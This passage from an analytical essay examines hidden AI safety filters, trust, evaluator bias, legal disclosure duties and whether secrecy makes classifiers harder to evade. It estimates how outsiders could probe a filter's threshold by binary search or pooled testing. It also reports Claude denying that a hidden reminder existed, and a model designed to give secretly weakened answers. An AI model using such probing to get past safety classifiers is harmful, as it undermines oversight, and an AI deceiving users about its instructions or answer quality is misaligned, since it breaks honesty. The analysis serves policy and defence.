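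Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied a smaller set of 1,482 English posts from 381 accounts. The posts date from August 6 to 14, 2025, when OpenAI first replaced GPT-4o, so they can't be about the safety router users discovered that September. Two researchers read all of them. About 27% expressed emotional attachment to the model, and about 13% described depending on it for work or other tasks.

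Lai then used lists of words and phrases to test whether posts about losing a choice also contained a particular kind of protest. Posts that mentioned a loss of choice were nearly twice as likely as the others to use the language of rights (27.7% versus 14.9%). They were not significantly more likely to express grief or betrayal. Of the 31 posts with the strongest wording, such as "forced" or "imposed", 16 also mentioned rights. Lai compares this to reactance, the psychological theory that people resist when someone openly takes away a freedom.

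Sixteen posts is a very small sample, and a handful of active users could have written them. People who describe a change as "forced" may already be thinking about rights, so we may not be able to tell from their wording what caused the protest. OpenAI also removed GPT-4o openly, whereas a hidden switch can't provoke the same resistance until people discover it. They may then feel the company took away their choice while pretending to respect it. TechRadar's subscribers made this complaint when they said ChatGPT's model menu was only for show.

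Neither study can show how typical users reacted. People who post under a campaign's hashtag care more than most, and their anger at losing a favourite model is hard to separate from their other complaints. Wu found the largest bursts of posts around GPT-4o's two removals, in August 2025 and February 2026, which suggests that losing the model mattered more to campaigners than the routing did.

Users may also be wrong about what they have lost. Many protesters said that newer models lacked GPT-4o's empathy. In *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) ran GPT-4o and two newer OpenAI models through the same 14 emotional conversations, five times each, and had an AI system score the replies from 1 to 10. The average empathy scores were almost identical, between 8.73 and 8.83. GPT-5-mini scored higher than GPT-4o on recognising a crisis (9.20 against 8.41) but lower on avoiding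 unsafe advice (9.28 against 9.70).

This doesn't prove the protesters wrong. The scores for empathy were already near the top of the scale, and an AI judge may miss the qualities that people valued in months of conversation. GPT-5-mini also isn't the safety model that ChatGPT's router used. But the result shows how a change in safety behaviour could feel like a change in personality. A user who distrusts a company after such a change may be reacting to something real but describing it inaccurately.

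### When every error looks suspicious

Discovering a hidden filter can also make people doubt answers that the filter didn't change. Once users learn that a company is willing to weaken answers without telling them, they have another possible explanation for any mistake. A programmer whose code fails may wonder whether Claude made an ordinary error or Anthropic's filter made the code worse.

Some experimental evidence suggests that this kind of doubt spreads. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) had 488 people seek advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim. Some participants saw on-screen labels that pointed out manipulative passages and the aim behind them. Their beliefs shifted 78% less towards that aim than those of the other participants, and they rated the chatbot as less ethical and less reliable. When the researchers later revealed the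 hidden aim to everyone, trust in AI in general fell in both groups, although only one chatbot had been involved in the deception.

Every participant had used the manipulative chatbot and none had used an honest one, so some of the fall in trust could have come from taking part in any study about AI's faults. Manipulating people is also much worse than leaving out details for safety, and users might judge a safety filter more kindly.

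For most people, a hidden filter is a poor reason to distrust a particular answer, because ordinary errors are much more common than filtering. Checking answers more carefully might still be worthwhile, and discovering the filter could even help someone who had trusted the chatbot too much.

However, Anthropic's estimate of 0.03% for the first Fable 5 safeguard covers only a filter that the company disclosed. Discovering that filter may also make people doubt the company's honesty and wonder whether it has others it hasn't mentioned. The low estimate can't settle that doubt, because it comes from the company itself.

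Outside evaluators have a more serious problem, since they may concentrate on the subjects a filter covers. Someone testing how much Fable 5 could speed up AI research would have asked many of the questions that the original safeguard covered. Suppose a hidden filter halves a model's success rate on every task it affects, and evaluators measure a rate of 40%. The unfiltered rate could be anywhere from 40%, if the filter affected none of their tasks, to 80%, if it affected all of them. Running more tasks would reduce the random error but not narrow this range.

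A hidden filter may lead evaluators to conclude that a model is less capable, and so less dangerous, than it is. Visible refusals avoid this problem. When Vals AI tested Fable 5, it could count the science questions that the model had refused and report its score with and without them. If the filter is hidden, the company can give evaluators an unfiltered version, but they then have to trust that the company has removed every filter.

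### Do most users care?

The argument against worrying about hidden filters is that most people never encounter them, and those who do rarely notice. The numbers partly support this. The Fable 5 safeguard affected 0.03% of traffic, so few ordinary users would have come across it. Wu's posts came from 6,270 accounts, which would be about one in 16,000 users even if ChatGPT had only 100 million, far fewer than it really had. The average post had fewer than 1,000 views.

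But the number of people who protest is a poor measure of how many would object if they knew. The 42% of Reddit users who hadn't noticed their own removals had not complained about them, and many were surprised or annoyed when the researchers told them. A company can't assume that users consent to a filter they don't know about. Protests by a small group can also have a large effect, as when OpenAI brought back GPT-4o within days. Many of the people who objected to the Fable 5 safeguard build, test or write about AI, so their distrust can influence what other people use.

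People can get used to a filter they have discovered. Some Facebook users learned from Eslami and colleagues that the News Feed didn't show all their friends' posts. They were surprised and angry at first, but two to six months later most were about as satisfied with Facebook as before, and many used it more actively and felt more in control. These users had seen what Facebook was hiding, which Fable 5's users could not do. People may forgive a filter more easily after inspecting its choices and finding most of them reasonable.

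Research on state censorship helps to explain why some discoveries cause a backlash and others don't. In *Resilience to Online Censorship*, a 2020 review, Roberts argues that people resist censorship when they are aware of it, want the information and have the means to get it. Governments therefore try to make censorship less noticeable and to reduce demand for what it hides. When China blocked Instagram, users there knew about it, missed their friends' photos and could install a VPN. But a person who learns that the government has blocked an unfamiliar foreign newspaper may not care.

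By this reasoning, a hidden AI filter should cause the strongest reaction among people who deal with the affected subject every day, can recognise a good answer and have an alternative to the filtered system. AI developers fit that description better than the pharmacology student does. A company that discloses a filter on a subject few people ask about might meet little resistance, even after hiding it for months.

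Anger can also fade without trust returning. Wu found that posts in the Keep4o campaign gradually declined after GPT-4o's retirement in February 2026. Some protesters may have come to like the newer models, but others may have given up or left, and the number of posts doesn't show how many did each. Suspicion can also outlast a protest, as it did with ChatGPT's routing.

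## Does secrecy make a filter harder to evade?

A company might accept some loss of trust if hiding a filter made it much harder to get past. Anthropic defended the hidden Fable 5 safeguard partly on these grounds in the post that Willison reproduced.

### Anthropic's argument, step by step

The post is only a few sentences long. Spelled out, the reasoning seems to be:

1. A notice tells the sender that the filter acted on a request.
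2. Someone who wants to get past the filter can vary the request, watch for the notice and learn where the filter draws its line.
3. A visible filter therefore has to work against people who know roughly where the line is. It needs either a wide margin around the harmful requests or more time in development.
4. A wide margin takes in more harmless requests.
5. Without notices, probing is much harder, so the company can draw the line close to the harmful requests.

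The first two steps are hard to dispute. The fourth holds wherever harmless requests resemble harmful ones, as they often do in biology.

The third is less certain. Fable 5's visible filters were broad at first. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, an article in a technology newsletter, reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered a switch to Opus 4.8 the day after the release, though not the day after that. But the notices weren't the only reason for this breadth, and Anthropic would have wanted to cover more of biology even with a hidden filter. It explained at launch that it no longer trusted a narrow filter for bioweapons questions, because well-resourced groups might seek help with risky research more generally.

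Two months later Anthropic cut biology fallbacks by about 85% and kept the notices. A visible filter can therefore become much narrower over time. The company checked that the retrained classifier still generally caught harmful and dual-use research questions, but its announcement gives no figures for how well it resists deliberate evasion. The retraining may have made the classifier more precise partly by making it easier to evade.

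The safeguard on AI development would be a more direct test, since Anthropic ran it first without notices and then with them. In the revised system card, Anthropic still describes the filter as narrow, but adds that it put robustness and coverage first in order to launch sooner, and would improve precision later. It doesn't say what share of traffic the visible version flags, so outsiders can't compare it with the 0.03% estimated for the hidden one. On the available evidence, secrecy saves a company development time, but there is less reason to think that a visible filter must stay broad.

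### What Kerckhoffs's principle does and doesn't settle

Security engineers often distrust arguments for secrecy because of a rule that the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs set out in 1883. He argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy learns exactly how it works. Only the key, the value that sets up the cipher for particular messages, should have to stay secret.

The rule suits ciphers because keys are hard to guess and easy to change. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, and with a good cipher, an almost correct guess reveals no more than a completely wrong one. If someone steals the key, its owners can choose another.

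A classifier's secret is the rule itself rather than a separate key, and every decision reveals a little of it. If a filter allows one question and flags a slightly more detailed one, the line must lie between them. Outsiders can also guess much of the rule from its purpose, since a filter against weapons has to react to questions about weapons. A company can't replace a classifier as quickly as a key. Anthropic spent several weeks rewriting the rules for its biology filter before retraining it.

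Kerckhoffs's principle is therefore useful mainly as a warning. Designers should assume that people will eventually learn the rule, and ask how much protection the filter would still give. This doesn't oblige a company to publish everything, and it doesn't prove that notices are harmless. Cryptography itself has an example of a harmful notice. In 2002 Serge Vaudenay showed that an attacker could read some encrypted messages without the key, even though the cipher was sound. The attack worked if the receiving computer's error messages revealed whether each message had the right padding, the filler that brings it up to a standard length.

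Engineers responded partly by making the errors look alike, and later by adopting designs that reject altered messages before decrypting them. Vaudenay's result supports Anthropic's concern about probing, but the later designs were the more durable fix, and they did not depend on hiding the errors.

### How people respond to a rule they know

Computer scientists have a theory of what happens when people change their behaviour to satisfy a classifier. In *Strategic Classification*, Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015) begin with the finding that children from homes with many books tend to do well at school. A school could select pupils by the number of books at home, but parents who found out could fill an attic with books that nobody reads.

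In the model, an operator publishes a rule *f*, which gives each person +1 for acceptance or −1 for rejection. A person who starts with features *x* can change them to *y* at a cost of *c*(*x*, *y*), and chooses the *y* that gives the largest value of

*f*(*y*) − *c*(*x*, *y*)

Moving from rejection to acceptance is worth 2, so people change only if the cost is less than 2. For someone facing an AI filter, *x* is the request they want to send and *y* is a reworded version. The cost includes the effort of rewording and anything useful lost in the new wording.

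Changing a request to get past a filter can be much harder when the request is harmful than when it is harmless. Hardt and colleagues tested their approach on spam from a Brazilian social network. A spammer can pass a filter by removing a link to malicious software, but then the message no longer serves its purpose. A rule based on features that a harmful request needs will be hard to evade even when everyone knows the rule.

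An operator can also compensate for evasion by being stricter. Suppose a lender scores applicants from 0 to 100, and only those who start with at least 50 will repay their loans. Anyone can raise their score with cosmetic improvements, such as opening an extra credit card, but adding more than 20 points would cost them more than a loan is worth. If the lender announces a pass mark of 50, everyone who starts with at least 30 gets a loan. If it announces 70, only the applicants who will repay get one, although those who start between 50 and 70 have to pay for cosmetic improvements.

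Hardt and colleagues call secrecy "not a robust solution", because rules can leak and outsiders can often work them out from decisions. They accept that some classifiers may need it. One reason may be their own finding that, for some cost functions, even a nearly optimal public rule is computationally intractable to find. Most later theory still assumes that people know the rule. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026), for instance, uses *strategic classification* to mean a game in which people respond to a published classifier.

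### How they respond to a rule they have to guess

Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, consider an operator that keeps its rule secret. People see some earlier decisions, form a guess *f̂* and respond to that. The operator, meanwhile, has tuned its rule as though everyone knew it. The "price of opacity" is the resulting change in its error rate:

price of opacity = err(*f*, *f̂*) − err(*f*, *f*)

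The first term is the share of people the operator misjudges when they respond to their guess about the rule, and the second is the share it misjudges when they respond to the real rule. If the first share is larger, hiding the rule makes the operator's decisions less accurate.

The lender shows how this can happen. The table assumes that all applicants make the same guess about the pass mark.

| Real pass mark | What applicants believe | Who gets a loan, by original score | Wrong decisions |
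|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 70 | 50 and over | 0% |
| 70 | 68 | 70 and over | 20% |
| 70 | 72 | 52 and over | 2% |
| 50 | 50 | 30 and over | 20% |
| 50 | 48 | 50 and over | 0% |
| 50 | 52 | 32 and over | 18% |

When the real pass mark is 70 and applicants believe it is 68, they are wrong about only 2% of scores. But this small error has a large effect because everyone who starts between 48 and 68 raises their score to exactly 68 and fails. The lender turns away every reliable applicant who started between 50 and 70, and the price of opacity is 20 percentage points.

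With a pass mark of 50, secrecy helps. The lender would make many bad loans if applicants knew the mark, but none if they all guessed 48. The price of opacity is then −20 points. The benefit depends on luck, because if they all guessed 52, the lender would make nearly all the bad loans again.

Anthropic's choice was between options from both halves of the table. A narrow hidden filter is like the pass mark of 50, which works only as long as people don't know how to respond to it. The mark of 70 is like a broad visible filter, since it allows for their response but causes honest people some trouble. The price of opacity compares the same rule with and without secrecy, so it can't be used alone to choose between a narrow secret rule and a broad public one.

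Ghalme and colleagues prove that secrecy must reduce accuracy if the share of people whose outcome it changes is more than twice the open rule's error rate. Suppose the open rule misjudges 5% of people. Secrecy can correct at most those 5%, so if it changes the outcome for 12%, at least 7% go from a right decision to a wrong one.

They also simulated the effect with 20,222 records from Prosper, a website where people lend to one another. Applicants could change six features, including how much of their card limit they used. Keeping the rule secret raised the error rate by about 9 percentage points when each applicant had seen only a few earlier decisions, and still by about 4 points when each had seen 4,096. When applicants had few examples to learn from, roughly half of the creditworthy ones were refused loans they would have got under an open rule. One applicant would have qualified without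 changing anything, but nearly all of that person's contacts had been refused. This gave the applicant a misleading picture of the rule, and the changes they made led to a refusal.

An AI company could avoid some of this loss because it sees how users reword their requests and can adjust the filter in response. The operator in the main model can't foresee users' guesses. Chatbot users can also try again more easily than loan applicants.

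The measure is also limited because it counts all mistakes equally. In this model, secrecy can turn acceptances into rejections but never the reverse. That is mostly a loss for a lender, but an AI company might be willing to turn away a thousand honest chemists to stop one person from making a weapon. It could then prefer a secret rule even if the price of opacity were high. This defence of secrecy would differ from Anthropic's, which was that secrecy reduces the number of harmless requests affected.

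### The cost of finding the line

The last step of Anthropic's argument, that hiding the notices makes probing much harder, is easier to put into numbers. Suppose a filter gives every request a risk score from 0 to 100 and acts on those above a secret threshold, and an outsider can write a request with any score they like.

If the filter announces each block, they can start at 50. If that request is blocked, the threshold is lower, so they try 25 next. If it gets through, they try 75. Each test halves the remaining range, so seven tests narrow it to 1/128 of its original size, or less than 1%.

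If the filter weakens answers without a notice, the outsider has to detect it from the quality of the answers. By the earlier estimate, detecting a fall in the success rate from 80% to 60% takes two groups of about 80 tasks, so seven such tests would take about 1,120. But with groups of that size, the outsider would still miss the filter in one test out of five, and one miss sends the rest of the search in the wrong direction. For a 95% chance of getting all seven tests right, the outsider would need about 3,300 tasks.

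Both searches would be much longer in practice, because real classifiers weigh many features of a text at once and nobody outside the company can choose a request's exact score. The comparison still gives a rough idea of what secrecy adds, which is a factor of at least 160 for every test.

Money would not be much of an obstacle. At Fable 5's launch prices, a short task with 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of input and 2,000 of output cost 11 cents, so 1,120 of them would have cost about $123. The greater risk for the outsider is that the company will notice. The search with notices would trigger the filter on about half of its seven requests, and a company could easily overlook three or four flags. The search without notices would trigger it about 280 times. Hiding the notices therefore serves the aim Anthropic stated at launch, which was for any remaining ways round its filters to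 be slow and costly enough for it to catch them before people used them widely.

Secrecy helps less where people can check answers automatically, as AI developers often can. The people from whom the Fable 5 safeguard was hidden were therefore unusually well equipped to find its effects.

Secrecy also makes it harder for honest users to tell whether a rewording has worked. With a notice, the pharmacology student can reword a wrongly blocked question about venom and see at once whether the new version gets through. Without a notice, the student would need 160 comparable tasks to find out whether the rewording had helped, and they have only one question.

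### Sharing the work

If a group of 112 people shares the 1,120 tasks, each person has to do only ten, and the flags are spread over 112 accounts. Ghalme and colleagues mention OpenSCHUFA, a German campaign that collected data from the public to work out the secret formula of the credit-rating agency SCHUFA.

Pooling results takes organisation, however, because participants have to run comparable tests and report ordinary results as well as striking ones. Forum users rarely do this, so a thousand of their complaints may reveal less than 112 coordinated testers running ten tasks each. Pooling therefore favours groups that can coordinate, whatever their intentions.

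*Information Discrepancy in Strategic Learning* (Bechavod, Podimata and colleagues, 2021) studies what happens when some groups learn more than others about a secret scoring rule. In its model, two groups try to infer the rule from their own members' results. Each group can learn only about features in which its members differ. For example, if nobody in a group has ever had a credit card, their results can't show how the rule treats card use.

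The people in this model make real improvements instead of cosmetic ones, and the operator chooses its rule to maximize overall improvement. Even so, one group can end up worse off than before. Suppose the rule rewards savings, and in one group the people with more savings also have more debt. Members can see that those with more of both score higher, but not why. If they increase both, the added debt may hurt them more than the added savings help. Bechavod and colleagues also identify conditions that prevent this, such as when change is about equally hard for both groups.

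With an AI filter, the well-informed group might be a security team whose members compare blocked requests every day. A freelance researcher with the same legitimate needs sees only their own results. If the filter gives notices and reasons, the freelancer learns from each block without colleagues' help. Secrecy therefore favours large organisations over individuals, and some of the people a company most wants to stop belong to organisations.

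### The cost of a broad filter

Anthropic is still right that a broad filter can wrongly flag many more harmless requests. Suppose that 100 of every million requests are harmful. A narrow filter with a false positive rate of 0.1% will wrongly flag about 1,000 harmless requests, while a broad one with a rate of 1% will flag about 10,000. If the narrow filter catches 90 of the harmful requests and the broad one catches 99, the broad filter makes about 9,000 more mistakes to catch nine more harmful requests, or about 1,000 mistakes for each additional catch.

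The hidden Fable 5 safeguard would have done better than either. Anthropic estimated that it affected 300 requests in a million, so its false positive rate was at most about 0.03%, even if all of those requests were harmless.

But a hidden mistake can do more damage than a visible one. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that on Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it answered itself, while the pass rate was 17.6% for tasks that the filters diverted to Opus 4.8. This gives only a rough idea of how much a visible fallback hurts performance, because the diverted tasks may have been harder or easier than the rest. A user who sees the notice can check the answer more carefully or ask another service, but without a notice, they might spend days building on a weakened answer.

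If a hidden mistake does a user more than ten times as much harm as a visible one, then 1,000 hidden mistakes are worse than 10,000 visible ones. The difference in harm is probably small for a casual question, but it could easily be more than tenfold for an engineer deciding how to run an expensive training job.

The number of visible mistakes can also fall quickly. Anthropic cut biology fallbacks by 85% in about two months. If false positives fell by the same proportion, 10,000 would become 1,500, which is close to the narrow filter's 1,000.

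### How long secrecy lasts, and against whom

Secrecy delays people most when they work alone and can't easily check the answers. Suppose such a person can run 50 tasks a day without attracting attention. The search of 1,120 tasks would take more than three weeks, and if the company moved the threshold every two weeks, the results would be out of date before the search ended. A hundred people each working at that rate could split the search and finish in under six hours. Frequent changes to the threshold would also undo what honest users had learned about wording their questions.

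The hidden Fable 5 safeguard was aimed at more capable targets, including the foreign adversaries that Anthropic's spokesperson mentioned to Quiroz-Gutierrez. Anthropic had previously identified large-scale attempts to copy Claude's abilities. Organisations that make such attempts can open many accounts and test answers automatically. Secrecy might have delayed them, but probably for less time than it would have delayed a lone engineer.

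Users can uncover a secret rule by testing, but an employee might also leak it, or someone might steal a copy of the classifier and test requests on it without sending any to the company. Anthropic itself revealed the safeguard's existence and subject in the system card. Exactly where the line was remained secret, but any AI developer who read the passage knew to check Fable 5's answers against another model's. Leaving the passage out would have kept the safeguard hidden for longer, but it would also have misled outside evaluators and probably caused a worse scandal when the safeguard was discovered.

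Fable 5's other filters gave notices from the start, so they show how well a visible filter can hold up against determined probing. Anthropic paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets past a model's safeguards on a wide range of requests. They found none in over 1,000 hours, though the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, made progress towards one in a brief trial. Anthropic also ran an automated attacker that had 400 turns to complete each short hacking task and could rewind or restart whenever the filter blocked it. Fable 5 resisted these attacks better than the company's earlier public models, although most of the tasks were simple.

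Despite these results, the filters weren't secure. Soon after the release, a technique for bypassing them prompted the US export controls that took Fable 5 offline. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that a new classifier blocks that technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic had added the classifier by July 1, less than three weeks after suspending the model. Notices may have helped people look for weaknesses, but without a comparable hidden filter, nobody can say how much difference they made.

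Anthropic can also deal with probing without secrecy. It keeps all traffic to its Mythos-class models, including Fable 5, for 30 days, partly to detect attacks that extend over many requests. Business customers lose some privacy, but if the company can spot someone testing the filter step by step, it has less need to hide the result of each test.

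## What should users be told, and what do laws and company policies require?

Hiding a filter slows down people who probe it, so a company loses some of that protection when it tells users that the filter has acted. Whether telling them is worthwhile depends partly on what honest users can do with the information.

### What users can do with a notice

If a chatbot tells the pharmacology student that an older model answered the question about snake venom, the student can report the mistake, ask another service or a lecturer, and check the answer before using it in an essay. The student can do all this even if the chatbot doesn't explain why the filter acted. Goldman reports that critics of the first Fable 5 safeguard considered it a basic expectation that a tool should either do what someone asks or tell them that it won't.

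Notices also help users hold a company to account. Leerssen (2023), in *An end to shadow banning?*, gives the example of YouTube, which bars some videos from earning advertising money. Until 2018, creators usually couldn't tell which of their videos it had barred. When YouTube began to show the status of each video, creators found decisions that looked inconsistent or discriminatory and criticised them publicly. Some moved to other platforms. Leerssen argues that platforms hide some sanctions to avoid bad press as well as to outwit spammers.

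Apart from helping people who probe the filter, a notice could upset a vulnerable user, or stop them writing about suicidal thoughts at all.

Doctors face a similar choice. In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court accepted a limited exception to doctors' duty to disclose a treatment's risks. A doctor may withhold this information if disclosing it would seriously harm the patient's health. The doctor has to make that judgement about a particular patient, whereas ChatGPT's router gave no notice to any user, vulnerable or not.

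### When telling the customer is a crime

Money-laundering law goes further and makes some notices illegal. In the UK, a bank that suspects a payment involves criminal money reports it to the National Crime Agency. Under the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002, an employee who tells the customer about the report, in a way likely to harm an investigation, risks up to two years in prison for "tipping off". The ban exists because a launderer who learned of the report could move the money or destroy records. The United States and the EU have similar bans.

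This secrecy comes with several safeguards. The agency has seven working days to object to the payment. If it objects, the bank has to wait up to another 31 days, which a court can extend by up to 186 days. Customers can also sue the bank later. After HSBC delayed several transfers, one customer claimed losses of more than $300 million. The Court of Appeal ruled in 2010 that HSBC had to prove at trial that its staff had suspected money laundering, and in 2012 the High Court found that they had.

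A hidden AI filter usually lacks these protections. The company alone decides what to hide and for how long, and no outside body learns about a particular case. Someone who receives a secretly weakened answer also can't tell that it was weakened, whereas the bank's customer can see that the money hasn't moved, because the ban covers the report and not the missing payment.

The comparison is stronger when an AI company reports a user to the police, because a warning might help them escape. It gives little support for secrecy about a homework question that the company does not intend to report.

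### The European duty to give reasons

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) is based on the principle that people should know when an online service restricts what they have posted. In the text published by the Council of the European Union, Article 14 covers all "intermediary services", which include services that carry, store or search for other people's information. Their terms must describe in plain language any restrictions they place on information from users, including the algorithms they use for moderation. They must also apply these restrictions proportionately and with regard to rights such as freedom of expression.

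Article 17 covers hosting services, which store information at a user's request. If a hosting service restricts something because it considers it illegal or against its terms, it must give the user "a clear and specific statement of reasons". This applies to demoting a post as well as removing it, and to suspending an account or part of the service. The user must receive the statement by the time the restriction begins. It has to explain:

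- what the service did and, where relevant, for how long and in which countries;
- the facts behind the decision;
- whether software found the content or made the decision;
- which law or contract term the content breaks, and why;
- how the user can challenge the decision.

The duty doesn't apply if the service has no contact details for the user, or if the content is "deceptive high-volume commercial content", which roughly means fraudulent spam. Under a separate rule, a service that receives an official order to remove illegal content must tell the user by the time it carries out the order, or at a time the authority sets, which may be later.

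Leerssen concludes that Article 17 effectively bans shadowbanning, with narrow exceptions, and thinks those exceptions may be too rigid. An earlier EU regulation, which protects businesses that sell through online platforms, lets a platform withhold its reasons from repeat offenders. Leerssen suggests separating notice, explanation and appeal, so that a service could still tell people about a sanction when a full explanation would be too burdensome or too useful to an attacker.

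### Mekić v X

The first known ruling on shadowbanning under Article 17 came from Amsterdam. In October 2023 Danny Mekić, a legal academic with a paid account on X, shared a news story about criticism of an EU plan to scan private chats for child abuse material. Other users then told him they couldn't find his account. He wrote to X and got an automated reply. In January 2024 X's lawyers confirmed that an automated system had restricted his account because of the post. X had since decided that the post broke no rule and lifted the restriction.

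According to the ruling of the Court of Amsterdam (2024), X had removed Mekić's posts from search results and non-followers' feeds, and had stopped suggesting his name. X argued that Article 17 covers restrictions on specific posts, not on a whole account. The court disagreed, because hiding an account also hides the posts in it. X also argued that it couldn't be expected to explain such decisions on such a large platform, but the court replied that the DSA places additional duties on large platforms.

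Mekić won little in practice. The court found that X had breached Article 17, but refused to declare this formally because he now knew the reason for the restriction and had claimed no harm from it. It ordered X to give him a proper point of contact and to pay $1.87 for the part of his subscription he had lost. *The DSA's first shadow banning case* (Leerssen, 2024) calls this payment the first award of damages under the DSA, but the court based it on breach of contract.

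That part of the ruling could help people who pay for chatbots. X's terms allowed it to change or withdraw paid features at any time without notice, and the court found this unfair to consumers. ChatGPT subscribers in the EU might make a similar argument if they didn't get the model they had chosen, without having to show that the DSA covers their chats. They would still have to prove the switch. Leerssen points out that showing an account is missing from search results is fairly easy, but proving a subtle demotion is much harder. Proving that a chatbot's answer was slightly weakened would be even harder.

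Mekić also used EU data protection law, the GDPR, to demand X's internal notes about his account. X released them with large parts blacked out. According to ICTRecht's *Data & Privacy Case Law Blog* (2026), the Amsterdam Court of Appeal read the full notes and rejected most of the redactions. X argued that the moderation labels would help people circumvent its systems, but it couldn't explain why showing them to Mekić would do so. The court did let X give only the day of automated actions, because the exact times could show bot operators how quickly its systems respond.

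Van Bruggen (2026), the Dutch state secretary for justice, wrote in reply to parliamentary questions that companies can successfully refuse access only in exceptional circumstances (*Antwoorden Kamervragen over de rechtelijke uitspraak*). But van Bruggen saw the court ruling as an application of existing law to one case, not a new interpretation.

The GDPR covers personal data on any kind of service, so it may help chatbot users more than Article 17 does. If an AI company keeps a record that its filter flagged a particular user's request, that user could ask to see it. But few people would ask unless they already suspected a filter.

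### Does the DSA cover a private chat?

The European Commission announced on August 31, 2026 that ChatGPT now falls under the DSA's strictest rules (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). It is classed as a "Very Large Online Search Engine", a category for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with extra duties, such as assessing and reducing risks to users' wellbeing and fundamental rights.

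ChatGPT often answers without searching the web, and it is unclear how far its DSA designation covers those answers. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, report that the European Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" and doesn't appear to have separated its functions. They see a case for treating the chat function as one of the "related systems" whose risks OpenAI must assess. ChatGPT's safety filters might then come under scrutiny too.

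Even so, users might have no right to a notice. Article 17 applies to hosting services, and a search engine isn't necessarily one. ChatGPT saves people's conversations, so it may also be a hosting service. But Article 17 concerns restrictions that a service imposes because of information the user provided. If a filter blocks the student's question because it seems to break OpenAI's terms, a lawyer could argue that OpenAI has suspended part of the service because of what the student wrote. OpenAI could reply that one blocked or weakened answer is not a suspension, and that the student didn't provide the answer. A filter with a wide safety margin also flags many requests that the company doesn't consider illegal or against its terms, and Article 17 might not cover those.

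Users are even less likely to have a right of appeal. Articles 20 and 21 let users complain for free, through a process the company can't leave entirely to software, and take disputes to outside bodies. But the articles apply only to online platforms, which are hosting services that spread users' information to the public, and a private chat doesn't do that.

Other parts of the DSA fit chatbots better. Article 15 requires all but small intermediary services to report every year on their moderation, including the accuracy and possible error rate of automated tools. If regulators applied this to a chatbot's safety filters, the public could learn roughly how often they flag harmless requests. Vermeulen and Lemoine also note that approved researchers will be able to request internal data from OpenAI to study systemic risks.

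### What the AI Act and American law add

The EU's AI Act adds little for individual users. Under Article 50, AI companies must make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless it is obvious. The article doesn't require them to disclose that a filter changed an answer. Companies that make general-purpose models must also document the models' capabilities and limitations for businesses that build on them. Under a voluntary code of practice, makers of the most powerful models report on their safeguards to the EU's AI Office, so a regulator could learn about a filter that users can't see.

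The United States has no general federal law that requires AI companies to announce their filters, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. Under its 1983 policy, leaving out information can be deceptive if doing so is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their choices.

The FTC's case against the phone company AT&T shows how this might apply. AT&T sold "unlimited" data plans but sharply slowed customers' connections after they used a certain amount of data, in some cases as little as two gigabytes a month. The FTC sued in 2014, arguing that AT&T had not adequately told customers about the limit. In 2019 AT&T agreed to pay $60 million and to disclose such limits prominently.

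Customers could similarly argue that an AI company misled them by selling access to a named model and then secretly weakening it. Disclosing this in a paragraph of a 319-page system card might be a poor defence, because the FTC considers what ordinary customers are likely to notice. But the FTC would have to show that the difference mattered to customers, which would be hard with a filter that affects 0.03% of traffic. The FTC doesn't appear to have brought a case over a hidden AI filter.

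### What companies promise

OpenAI and Anthropic have each published a description of how their models should behave. In the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, OpenAI says its models should normally make it clear when they aren't fully complying with a request, though they need not always explain why. Anthropic is more explicit in Claude's constitution, published in January 2026. Claude may decline all or part of a task without giving a reason, but it must not deliver a deliberately weakened answer while pretending otherwise, which Anthropic regards as a form of dishonesty. Claude should also tell people what it can't help with, even if the business that deployed it has instructed it differently, so that they can look elsewhere.

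These rules would exclude the deliberately vague replies that participants in Zheng and colleagues' experiment preferred to open refusals. A model could still give general information, as long as the reply stated that the details were left out.

Both documents mainly govern the model, not the software around it. OpenAI describes the Model Spec as one part of its approach, alongside its usage policies and safety measures such as monitoring. Anthropic says in the constitution that it has other safeguards that work independently of Claude. Neither company promises in these documents to tell users when a separate classifier acts. OpenAI comes closer, because in 2025 it added a commitment that people should be able to see the important rules behind its models' behaviour. It also promised to disclose more when it changes that behaviour significantly, for example through hidden instructions.

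ChatGPT's safety router probably didn't break any rule for the model, since the safety model may have answered every message as well as it could. The router fits less well with OpenAI's commitment about rules, because the company explained the router's full scope only after users had found it. OpenAI could have met this commitment with a fuller announcement and no notices, because the commitment covers the rules, not each use of them.

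The first Fable 5 safeguard is harder to judge because Anthropic didn't say which method it used. If the safeguard added an instruction to be vague, Claude had to ignore the instruction or give the kind of answer that Anthropic calls dishonest. A steering vector could weaken the answer without Claude having any instruction to hide, so only Anthropic would be responsible for the concealment. Fine-tuning falls in between. It is a form of training, and Anthropic says the constitution takes priority over its other training guidance.

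The method makes little difference to users. Someone who had read the constitution in June 2026 could reasonably have expected that Claude would never secretly give them a worse answer, but Fable 5 was designed to do that in some cases.

Under the constitution, Claude may keep its instructions confidential but should not deny that they exist. If the developer described the exchange about ethics reminders accurately, Claude broke this rule when it said there was no reminder.

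### What each kind of disclosure reveals

A company can combine several kinds of disclosure, which differ in how much they help honest users and attackers.

| Option | What an honest user learns | What an attacker learns |
|---|---|---|
| General statement | That a filter exists and roughly what it covers | Which subjects to test |
| Notice of each event | That this answer needs checking, or that another service might do better | The result of each test |
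| Reason category | Which subject caused the problem | Little more than the notice reveals, since the subject is usually obvious from the request |
| Appeal | Whether a reviewer agrees with the filter | A reviewer's view of a borderline request, after a delay |
| Verified access | How to get fuller answers, if they qualify | That a verified account is worth stealing |
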